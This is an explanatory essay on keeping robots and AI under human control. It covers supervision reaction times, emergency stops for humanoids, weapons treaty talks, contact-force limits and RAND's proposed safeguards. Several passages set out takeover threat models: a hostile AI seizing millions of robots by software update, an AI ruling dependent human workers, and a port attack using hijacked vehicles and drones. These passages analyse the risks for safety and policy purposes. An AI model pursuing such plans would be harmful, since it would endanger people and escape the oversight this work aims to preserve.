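Humanoids are only a small share of the world's machines. Five million robots work in factories (Euronews, *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested*, 2026), though most of them do a narrow job in one place. Ukraine alone made well over a million drones in 2024. An AI wouldn't have to build its own bodies if people had already built them. RAND, an American research institute, warns that a software update could give a hostile AI control of millions of ordinary robots.

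### Needing people alive

A machine that depends on human labour has a reason not to destroy the people who provide it. In the earlier bargaining example, machines with a 95 percent chance of winning a war could demand all of a dam's electricity, assuming the war would do them damage worth only 0.1 of the prize. Suppose the damage would instead be 0.6, because the people who maintain the turbines would die or leave and be hard to replace. With the same chance of winning, the machines could then expect only 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35 from fighting, so people might keep as much as 65 percent of the electricity.

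RAND researchers reached a related conclusion when they studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tested it against nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, asking whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to.

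"On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence", a RAND report, concluded that a nuclear war would most likely leave survivors because people are so numerous and so spread out. It found that a pandemic or deliberately caused extreme warming could in principle kill everyone, but that either would be immensely hard to bring about. In each scenario, an AI would have to aim at extinction, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep running without human support.

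The last condition matters because a catastrophe that killed most people would also stop most power stations, and the AI would still have to deal with the survivors. A very persuasive AI might get help before the collapse. Afterwards it would need machines that could keep its computers running, and human-level intelligence alone wouldn't provide them.

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that an AI could take control while killing far fewer people. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 percent of the country's population. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to do anything else, including causing human extinction.

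The 0.01 percent leaves out other deaths in the invasion, and a German army was already in the country. One reader also pointed out that RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. But the objection shows why a machine's dependence on human labour protects people less than it seems to. Most Dutch workers went on working under the occupation, so Germany didn't need to do without them. A machine that needs human workers has a reason to keep them alive and may also have a reason to rule them.

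Dependence on human labour gives people power only if they can refuse to work and nobody can replace them. In September 1944 about 30,000 Dutch railway workers went on strike to help the Allied advance. The Germans brought in their own railway staff and kept military trains running, then blocked food shipments, which contributed to a famine that winter. Machines that could run their own trains would be in the same position as the Germans.

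### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra calls an AI self-sufficient if, together with its factories, mines, power stations and robots, it could keep increasing its own population without human labour. If a plague killed every human, such an AI could still repair its equipment, produce electricity and make new chips, starting with quartz from the ground.

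Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years, thinks 50 years is about as likely to be too early as too late, and gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Much of the disagreement is about why today's humanoids aren't more useful. Cotra suspects their software limits them more than their bodies do, in which case better software could quickly put existing robots to use. Lee thinks robots' hands and balance are still far behind people's. The evidence on hands is mixed. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* says the best hands now match or surpass human dexterity, but robots in tests still fumble with plugs. They fumble less when people steer them, which gives Cotra's view some support.

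Lee's other worry is repair, and it may be the stronger one. A human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might need repairs after a few days. His example is Starship, whose simple delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years before the debate. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, perhaps because of maintenance costs and low profits.

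A rough calculation shows how much durability matters. Suppose companies build 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their output every year. By the end of 2036 they will have built about 102 million in total, including 51 million in the last year. If each robot lasts two years, about 77 million will then be working. If each lasts only a week, about 1 million will be, because nearly all of the output will go into replacing broken robots.

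Cotra asks whether people should extrapolate such a trend once everyone agrees that the robots' bodies are good enough. Lee accepts that manufacturing costs tend to fall predictably as output grows, but doesn't think this solves the repair problem. He doesn't think a working prototype with all the relevant human abilities exists yet, and he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from that prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

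Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know details such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of this work, since automating it is profitable, and that a capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

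Lee doubts that replacing the workers would be so profitable unless it also made the factories faster. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, points out that a shortage of trained staff already makes it hard to build chip factories in the United States. The shortage seems a good reason for companies to try replacing workers, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will also record the knowledge needed at every mine and pump supplier.

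Lee argues that automation may stop just short of replacing people. A cheap robot bolted to the floor can often do 90 percent of a job if a person brings it a box of parts, so a company may never find it worthwhile to build a humanoid for the other 10 percent. Toyota's plans fit this pattern. The company expects to need about 400,000 robots from 2028, but most would be conventional industrial machines, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026).

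Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining tasks, much as general language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. One robotics founder quoted in the Hindustan Times expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. This would be a large step, but assembling a robot from motors and chips is much easier than making the motors and chips.

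Cotra's forecast also relies partly on AI becoming much more intelligent. She thinks superintelligent AI might skip robots and invent tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. That route is much less plausible for AI that is only as intelligent as people, so her reasoning would give a later date for such AI than the one she offers. Lee's doubts about repair and scale are also stronger for AI at that level.

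### What would favour each view

Lee and Cotra mostly agree on what to watch, but Lee puts more weight on humanoid robots, and Cotra on how much of the AI supply chain has been automated by any means.

| What to watch | Would favour Cotra | Would favour Lee | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid production | It keeps doubling each year | It stalls while specialised robots improve | Growing about threefold a year |
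| Cost and repair | Cheap robots work for years | Robots keep going back to the factory | Prices are falling; long-term reliability is unproven |
| Hands | Steady improvement, or a good hand that only needs funding | Little progress despite heavy spending | Improving, but still disputed |
| Work in factories, mines and power stations | Robots take over repairs and odd jobs too | People keep the last 1 to 5 percent | Factory humanoids are mostly in trials |

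Lee says that cheap, reliable robots could do most tasks even with poor hands if engineers redesigned other machines for them, for example by adding bigger knobs. He would therefore think he was wrong if the number of even mediocre humanoids rose rapidly.

Cotra would also like someone to measure how many people AI still needs. She guesses that it takes tens of millions to sustain today's AI systems. If that number were 50 million and machines took over 99 percent of the work, the rest would still require 500,000 people. They would also have to be in the right places, since a technician in Taiwan can't clear a blockage at a mine in Chile. Lee thinks that, for this reason, an AI-run economy would need far more than a few thousand people, even if the AI instructed them through earpieces.

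The number of people whose labour AI depends on matters for safety well before it reaches zero. Tens of millions of people in many countries would be hard to coerce all at once, and a strike by even some of them could do serious damage. If AI needed only a thousand people, a hostile AI could rely on a thousand who were frightened or well paid, and everyone else's refusal to work would make no difference.

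## Supervising and stopping machines that act faster than people

A supervisor who sees a robot about to walk into someone may have one second to stop it. A strike may take weeks to affect a machine that depends on human labour, which is too slow to prevent such an accident. How well people can control a fast machine depends partly on how they and the machine divide the decisions.

A person can supervise a machine in three basic ways. Under *approval*, the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to agree. Under *watching*, the machine acts on its own while a person looks on and can step in, like a driver whose car is steering itself. Under *preset limits*, a person decides beforehand what the machine may do and reviews the results later. Engineers often describe the person in these arrangements as "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", respectively.

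Approval gives people the most control over each action, but it is slow. A supervisor who needs 10 seconds to check a proposal can check 360 an hour. A warehouse robot that picks up something every two seconds would need five supervisors to check its 1,800 proposals an hour. Most systems therefore mix the arrangements. For example, a person might approve a delivery robot's route and leave its steering to preset limits.

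### How long a supervisor has

Watching works only if the supervisor can step in before the harm happens:

time to notice + understand + decide + act < time until harm.

The time to act includes the time the machine takes to stop after the command. Suppose a humanoid robot two metres from a technician starts walking towards them at 1.5 metres per second. A supervisor already has a finger on the stop button and needs one second in all to see the movement, realise it is wrong and press it. The robot then slows by 1.5 metres per second every second. The table compares this case with an automatic sensor that responds in 0.05 seconds, and with a slower robot.

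| Who stops the robot | Robot's speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m | 0.75 m | 2.25 m (hits the technician) |
| Automatic sensor | 1.5 m/s | 0.08 m | 0.75 m | 0.83 m |
| Supervisor | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.08 m | 0.58 m |

A supervisor can correct a machine's mistake only until it becomes irreversible, which may happen early in a long task. Suppose a robot spends an hour sorting 60 boxes of old files, and a supervisor checks every ten minutes and needs five minutes to find and correct a mistake. If a lorry collects the unwanted boxes at the end of the hour, the supervisor can correct any mistake from the first 50 minutes. But if the robot feeds each unwanted box straight into a shredder, it could destroy up to ten boxes between checks. Requiring approval would work well here if the robot set the unwanted boxes aside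 and asked once before shredding them all.

### How quickly drivers take back control

Most of the evidence on how fast people step in comes from studies of cars that partly drive themselves. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments, nearly all in driving simulators. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds after a warning, or after the first sign of danger, to brake, steer or press a button. A car at 120 kilometres per hour travels about 90 metres in that time.

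Drivers' average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across different conditions. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. Drivers generally took longer when they had more time, so a slow takeover may not reflect how fast the driver could have been.

Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average. Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they had to take over, so experiments that repeat the test probably overstate how well people would do in a real emergency. Warnings help, though estimates of how much vary. Zhang and colleagues found that they saved 0.58 seconds on average, while *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, associates alerts with a reduction of about 65 percent.

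*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a newer review of 100 articles, emphasizes the spread of drivers' times more than the average. It points out that a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. If nine drivers take 2 seconds and the tenth takes 12, the average is 3 seconds, but a car that allows 5 seconds still gives one driver in ten too little time.

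Experiments often give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over, which may be too little. Liang and colleagues compared the times that earlier studies recommended with the times drivers took. On average, drivers needed 2.65 seconds, and the recommendations allowed 6 seconds more. To give 8.65 seconds' notice at 120 kilometres per hour, a car would have to detect a hazard almost 290 metres away. Warning drivers too early can also cause problems, because they may take the warning for a false alarm.

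These figures assume that the car knows it needs help. A car that fails to recognise a stationary lorry won't warn anyone about it.

Drivers on real roads often step in without a warning. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars that control their own speed and steering while the driver watches the road. It analyses 6,206 of them, which happened while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In about two-thirds of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they started before the system switched off.

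The danger often kept growing after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, the time to collision reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

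This shows that a supervisor who has begun to act may still need another second or so before the action takes effect. The drivers didn't necessarily make things worse, since they may have taken over because the gap was closing. The recordings also leave out drivers who should have taken over but never did.

### When attention fades

The classic evidence on long periods of watching comes from tests the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported in 1948. People watched a pointer tick round a blank clock face for two hours and had to respond whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Watching a road is less monotonous, so the percentages don't carry over to driving, but Liang and colleagues list long passive monitoring as a cause of fatigue in drivers.

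In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software didn't identify her correctly. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and looked back at the road about one second before the car hit her. An attentive driver would probably have had time to brake.

More reliable machines are harder to supervise. If a machine needs help once in 1,000 hours, someone who supervises it for 2,000 hours a year gets two chances to practise stepping in, and has almost nothing to do in between.

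### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Supervisors can also fail when they have plenty of time, because they don't understand what is going wrong. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital was using new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers. A technician had forgotten to install it on the eighth, where a disused program started running again when the market opened. In about 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, the firm made about 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. It lost more than $460 million.

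The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began. Nobody had designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them. Once the losses started, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. The disused program then began to run on those servers too, which made the problem worse. The engineers had acted early enough that a correct fix would have saved the firm a lot of money, but they had misunderstood the fault.

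### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Most machines are easy to make safe once somebody decides to stop them. A saw, for example, soon stops turning when its power is cut. A walking robot is harder to stop safely, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains. It stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto somebody.

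Agility Robotics' newest humanoid, Digit 5, weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If it toppled like a plank, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, and it could hit someone standing more than a metre and a half away.

A *category 0* emergency stop cuts the power at once, while a *category 1* stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest. A balancing robot needs something like a category 1 stop, but this relies on the robot's own software, which may have caused the emergency.

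Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a work area for a small humanoid robot. A curtain of light beams covered the open side, and if anything crossed it, a safety controller sent the robot a radio command to stand still. Established methods could show how reliable the beams and the controller were, but not how reliable the robot's response was, because nobody had a figure for how often its balancing program would fail dangerously.

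A robot in the middle of a fast stride may also be unable to stop without falling. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a program that predicts whether a robot could stop safely from its current position. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, use such predictions to choose how the robot responds to a stop command. If an upright stop looks possible, the robot attempts one. Otherwise its joints resist movement without holding it up, which should soften the fall.

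In simulation, the stopping program brought the robot to a standing stop in 96.4 percent of 179,650 attempts from a wide range of poses. It succeeded more than 94 percent of the time at speeds below 2 metres per second but became unreliable between 2 and 3 metres per second, well below the speed of the sprinters in Beijing, who ran at more than 10. With a system like this, a person chooses when to stop the robot, but software controls the stopping movement because no person could judge the robot's balance quickly enough.

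Agility Robotics learned about falls by its humanoid robot, Digit, from customers' sites. In *Built for the Real World*, the company admits that an earlier Digit would fall if it lost contact with its external safety controller. Agility then put a separate safety computer inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can halt without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The robots still had to work behind barriers.

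Digit 5, which Agility presented in September 2026, is meant to work without them. If it detects a person at a distance, it moves aside or waits for them to pass. If they come very close, it can bend its legs and sit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner. Kneeling is a safety measure rather than a fear response, since a kneeling robot has less far to fall and can't walk into anyone, though it still has to balance on the way down.

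The design is sensible, but there is little evidence yet that it works. Agility expects the first customers to receive Digit 5 in the first half of 2027. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) notes that legged robots are still less predictable than wheeled ones and riskier to stand near. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, warns that buyers can learn nothing from a polished demonstration about the rare, confusing situations that determine whether a robot is safe. The first international standard for such machines, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a draft in 2026.

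### Human control of weapons

When a machine is a weapon, somebody intends the harm, and the dispute is about how much of the decision a person must make. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) describes autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, use sensors to find a target and then fire without a person's approval. The Red Cross, campaigners and many governments want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and requires "meaningful human control" over the rest.

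The word "meaningful" is there because someone can approve an attack without really controlling it. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both of its crew. The Patriot system had misclassified the jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and little means of discovering the mistake, so their approval added almost no protection.

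Fox News' *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow* quotes an objection to a treaty from Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute. She argues that existing international law should govern if it is sufficient, and that new rules could weaken national sovereignty. The laws of war already require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it is unclear whether they require a person to make that distinction. The campaigners want to settle that question.

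A stronger objection is that people may be too slow to approve every shot. A missile that flies at 900 metres per second and appears on a ship's radar 20 kilometres away will arrive in about 22 seconds. If ten arrive together, an officer would have about two seconds to approve each shot, so requiring approval could lead to the loss of the ship. A treaty could instead limit the types of target and where and for how long a weapon may operate, as the Red Cross has proposed. An officer could then switch on a defence that fires only at incoming missiles, and switch it off when the danger has passed.

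The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because a replaceable machine doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself. That restraint would save lives only if the robots could reliably tell combatants from civilians. Identical robots could also all make the same mistake.

Countries have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that a 2021 review conference agreed only to ten more days of talks. The United States had suggested considering a code of conduct, but few countries supported the idea.

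The next review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Seven countries, not led by any major military power, had proposed negotiating binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group can recommend making the instrument binding, but nobody has committed to doing so.

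Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". Campaigners quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called it watered down. The result is a modest step beyond 2021 because the countries have now agreed to work on an instrument, but it puts no new limits on any weapon before 2028.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as countries did for landmines and cluster munitions. A single country couldn't block it, but the treaty wouldn't bind countries that refused to join. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the landmine treaty.

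### Whether oversight has to be as fast as the machine

People may be able to control machines that act faster than they do by setting limits in advance, using automatic monitors and slowing the machine down when necessary. An electrical fuse, for example, cuts the current faster than a person could, and nobody has to watch it because an engineer has already chosen the limit. This is a good reply to the claim that people can never control anything faster than themselves, but each method works only under certain conditions.

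Preset limits require somebody to foresee the danger and describe it in terms a machine can measure. The light curtain at Siemens meets this requirement easily because it only has to detect that something has crossed the beams. An instruction like "Don't upset the patients" is much harder to turn into a limit. A robot as intelligent as a person could understand it, but the limit would then depend on the robot's judgement, which the limit was supposed to check.

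A limit also has to be able to stop the machine. Knight Capital had set a $2 million limit for the account where its unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that would halt trading. Reviewing the results afterwards is useful only if the first mistake is small enough to survive.

Automatic monitors can be as fast as the machine they supervise, but the two must not fail at the same time or for the same reasons. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous mistake in one task in 1,000, and its monitor misses one mistake in 100. If the failures are unrelated, one task in 100,000 ends in harm. Now suppose a tenth of the robot's mistakes come from a dirty camera that the monitor also uses, and the monitor misses all of those. About one task in 9,200 then ends in harm, nearly 11 times the earlier rate.

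A cautious monitor will also interfere when it doesn't need to. Long and colleagues' system wrongly approved an upright stop in only about 4 percent of the cases where the robot would fall. But if their published error rates all describe the same simulated trials, it also refused about a third of the stops that would have worked. In a factory, each of those refusals would mean an avoidable fall, and a manager might be tempted to make the monitor less strict.

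Slowing a machine down gives people more time to stop it. In the earlier example, the supervisor failed to stop a robot walking at 1.5 metres per second but easily stopped one walking at 0.5. Stock exchanges similarly pause trading after a sharp fall. In the United States, a 7 percent drop in the main share index at most times of the trading day stops the whole market for 15 minutes, which gives people time to find out what is happening.

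But some tasks can't be done slowly. A ship's defences have to fire before the missile arrives, and a car that drives too slowly on a motorway endangers the traffic behind it. A company may also refuse to slow its machines if its competitors don't slow theirs. Slowing down is therefore most practical when the machine is close to people or about to do something irreversible. The robot with the old files could sort all 60 boxes at full speed, as long as it waited for a person before starting the shredder.

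## Limiting what robot bodies can do

Slowing a robot down near people works only if sensors reliably detect them. A manufacturer could instead build robots that are never strong or fast enough to be hard for people to control. Hart treated the rough physical equality of humans as a fact that could have been otherwise. Engineers choose how powerful a robot's body is, so they could give a machine as intelligent as a person a body no more powerful than a person's.

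### Tesla's plan for a weak robot

When Elon Musk announced Tesla's humanoid robot in August 2021, he said people would be able to "run away from it and most likely overpower it". The planned robot would be 1.73 metres tall, weigh 57 kilograms and have a top speed of 5 miles per hour, according to InsideEVs. Fortune (2021) reported that it would be able to lift 68 kilograms and carry 20.

A healthy adult could probably outrun a robot limited to five miles per hour (2.2 metres per second, a gentle jog) over a short distance. But many old people and small children can't jog, and few adults could keep up that pace for as long as a robot with enough battery, which would cover 16 kilometres in two hours. Most people would have shut a door or phoned for help long before then. Overpowering the robot would be harder. It can lift 68 kilograms, which many adults can't, so the claim that a person could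 "most likely" overpower it seems optimistic for anyone small or frail.

Humanoids offered for sale since then vary widely. 1X's NEO, designed for homes, weighs about 30 kilograms, though 1X says it can lift about 70. Unitree's H1 reached 3.3 metres per second in 2024, about 50% faster than Musk's limit. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 90 kilograms, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, and Agility's Digit 5 weighs 129. Few people could hold down a machine that heavy, and it might fall on anyone who pushed it over.

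The robot sprinters in Beijing ran at more than five times Musk's speed limit, but the best weightlifting robot at the same games raised only 16 kilograms, so a robot that nobody could outrun may still be fairly easy to overpower.

### Energy in a collision

Cutting a robot's top speed reduces the harm from a collision more than cutting its weight by the same percentage, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed but only in proportion to mass. A 75-kilogram robot walking at 1.4 metres per second has about 74 joules of kinetic energy, as much as it would gain by falling 10 centimetres. At 11 metres per second it has about 4,500 joules, some 60 times as much, which it would gain by falling 6 metres. Tesla's planned robot would have had about 140 joules at top speed.

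But a speed limit doesn't make a fall gentler. If the same 75-kilogram robot topples from a standstill and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, it releases about 590 joules, eight times its kinetic energy while walking.

### How hard a robot may press

Robot arms that work beside people must not exceed limits on how hard they touch a person. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published these limits in 2016 as ISO/TS 15066. They are now part of the standard ISO 10218-2:2025, according to Humanoid Liability, an unofficial guide. To help set the limits, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt.

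The permitted force is twice as high for a blow as for a squeeze, because the person can recoil from a blow. In a squeeze, the robot traps part of the body against something, such as a hand against a table.

| Part of the body | Limit for a squeeze | Limit for a blow |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No figure |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | No figure |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
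| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 420 N |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 440 N |

A force of 140 newtons is about the weight of a 14-kilogram suitcase. ISO gives no figure for blows to the head because it expects designers to prevent them wherever they reasonably can.

There are also limits on pressure, since the same force does more damage through a smaller area. For the breastbone, the limit is 120 newtons per square centimetre. A force of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of milk, produces 1,000 newtons per square centimetre through a tip of one square millimetre. A robot whose bare hands stay well within every limit could therefore exceed the pressure limits when using a screwdriver.

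Engineers can turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring that the robot compresses. The highest permitted speed is

*v* = *F*/√(μ*k*),

where *F* is the force limit, *k* is the stiffness of that part of the body, and μ combines the masses of the robot and the body part: 1/μ = 1/*m*₁ + 1/*m*₂. For the chest, ISO uses a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kilograms. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms may then hit the chest at up to 0.93 metres per second. A rigid 75-kilogram humanoid would have to walk at no more than 0.35 metres per second, a quarter of normal walking pace.

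The formula is too strict for humanoids because ISO intended it for robot arms, and a humanoid's joints can give way in a collision. Padding also helps, but the rigid robot would need about 17 centimetres of soft padding to stay within the limit when walking into someone at a normal pace. In practice, a walking robot has to avoid most collisions, so its safety depends on sensors and software even if its body is fairly weak.

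Exceeding a limit doesn't necessarily injure anyone, because the limits are based on where pain begins. People probably exceed some of them when they jostle on a crowded platform. Fracturing an adult's skull typically takes a few thousand newtons, far above the 130 allowed for a squeeze. However, the limits come from tests on healthy adult volunteers, and a robot in a home may bump into a toddler or someone with brittle bones.

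### Injuries so far

Industrial robots have killed people for decades. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes deaths in 1979, 1981 and 1984, and the ways people got round safeguards. In 1979, a robot at a Ford factory in Michigan struck and killed Robert Williams, who had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts.

Later accidents were often similar. In March 2018 an American worker adjusted a sensor among three robots and asked the operator to restart them. The worker watched two cycles without trouble, then stepped in during the third, and a robot came down on the worker's head, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* describes a worker who went into a machine in 2019 to fix a laser and closed the safety door behind them.

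These robots were strong and didn't detect the person, who had entered a space meant for the machine. None of them was intelligent or hostile. A fence prevents many such accidents, but a humanoid that walks around a workplace can endanger people wherever it goes.

Makers of humanoids told the Wall Street Journal, in the article Mint carried in 2026, that they knew of no humanoid that had killed or seriously hurt anyone. One humanoid had kicked a small child during a performance in China, and another had danced out of control in a restaurant. This record is only mildly reassuring, because there are few humanoids and most don't yet work close to people. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that injuries in industry rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots.

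Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the robot company Figure AI, made more serious claims in a 2025 lawsuit against it. According to *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* by Thubron, he alleges that he warned executives that the company's robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that the company gutted his safety plan in the same month it closed a large investment round, and dismissed him in September 2025 after he complained. Figure says that it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are false.

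The claim about skulls is physically plausible, whether or not it is true of Figure's robots. Using ISO's values for the stiffness and mass of the head, the spring model implies that a hard arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms, moving at 5 metres per second, would hit with a force of about 3,000 newtons. A good boxer can punch about that hard. So a robot could be this dangerous without being stronger than a person, and an employer would have good reason to worry about any worker, human or robot, that might hit people at random.

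### RAND's case against general-purpose bodies

Contact limits mainly address accidents. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), treats the large-scale hijacking of robots as the greater concern. It considers AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, so its argument doesn't require AI that is cleverer than people.

They think the most dangerous robots would combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run such an AI. A factory arm may be dexterous but can't move around, and a driverless car can go almost anywhere there is a road but can't open a valve. A humanoid could both move around and use its hands. If its AI runs in a distant data centre, people can stop the robot by cutting the connection, but this wouldn't work if the AI runs onboard.

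In one of the paper's worst-case scenarios, robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other vehicles block the motorways to keep emergency services out, and driverless trains block the railways. The attack threatens a million people and disrupts a third of the country's container shipping. Repairs are slow because robots have taken over much of the work and few people still know how to do it.

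Vermeer and colleagues arrange their remedies as a pyramid. The base is safe design, such as software that takes a failing robot somewhere it can wait for help. The middle is security against tampering and hacking. The top is laws, including liability for manufacturers and bans on the riskiest combinations of abilities.

The paper's list of possible rules is more specific:

- Limit the speed, range of motion and turning force of some robots. A robot that helps old people might have a weak grip so that it can't pinch them.
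- Keep human-level AI out of the software that controls mobile robots, and use narrower AI for navigation and tasks.
- Install updates only while the robot is at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station.
- Block wireless signals, except for an encrypted channel that lets an authorised person take control.
- Make robots respond to transmitters that warn them away from places such as oil refineries.

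Some of these rules could conflict. The channel that lets an official steer a hijacked robot to safety also lets in an attacker who steals the official's credentials. Updating robots only by cable would make it harder to hijack a million of them at once, but it would also delay an urgent fix to any robot away from its charger.

The paper's more general advice is to give a robot only the abilities its job requires and to make designers justify any others. It points out that a hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. A vacuum cleaner doesn't need hands, so its owner loses nothing if they are left off. This rule is better than only making robots weak, because it also covers sensors and computing. For example, a robot with no microphone can't record a conversation, no matter how its software changes.

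The rule has two weaknesses. First, an AI that controls a warehouse's carts, arms and doors may be able to do most of what a humanoid could, although each device is specialised. Second, much of the damage in the port attack comes from explosives and from vehicles that don't need hands to drive them. Limiting humanoids' strength would make it harder to load the explosives, but the vehicles could still block the roads.

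Vermeer and colleagues think nearly all, perhaps all, broad restrictions on combinations of abilities would harm economic competitiveness, because the abilities that make a robot useful also make it dangerous in the wrong hands. Bans would also be hard to enforce, since inspectors couldn't examine every robot, and a company could meet the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. They therefore prefer restrictions that depend on the setting. For example, a cleaning robot could work in most offices but not in a military command centre.

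### The rules in 2026

No international standard yet covers humanoids that walk around a factory. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that have to balance, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots doesn't apply in industry.

The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, would fill that gap only for workplaces closed to the public. It would not cover robots in homes or in military use, or robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. ISO expects to publish it by mid-2028.

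For homes, ISO is updating its 12-year-old requirements for personal care robots. The proposed version covers how to identify hazards and assess risks but sets no limits and offers no test methods, according to a summary of IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, considers this a serious problem. Without a limit or a test, two companies could assess the same grip and disagree about whether it was safe.

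In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety. Fewer covered cybersecurity, which matters most for RAND's scenarios.

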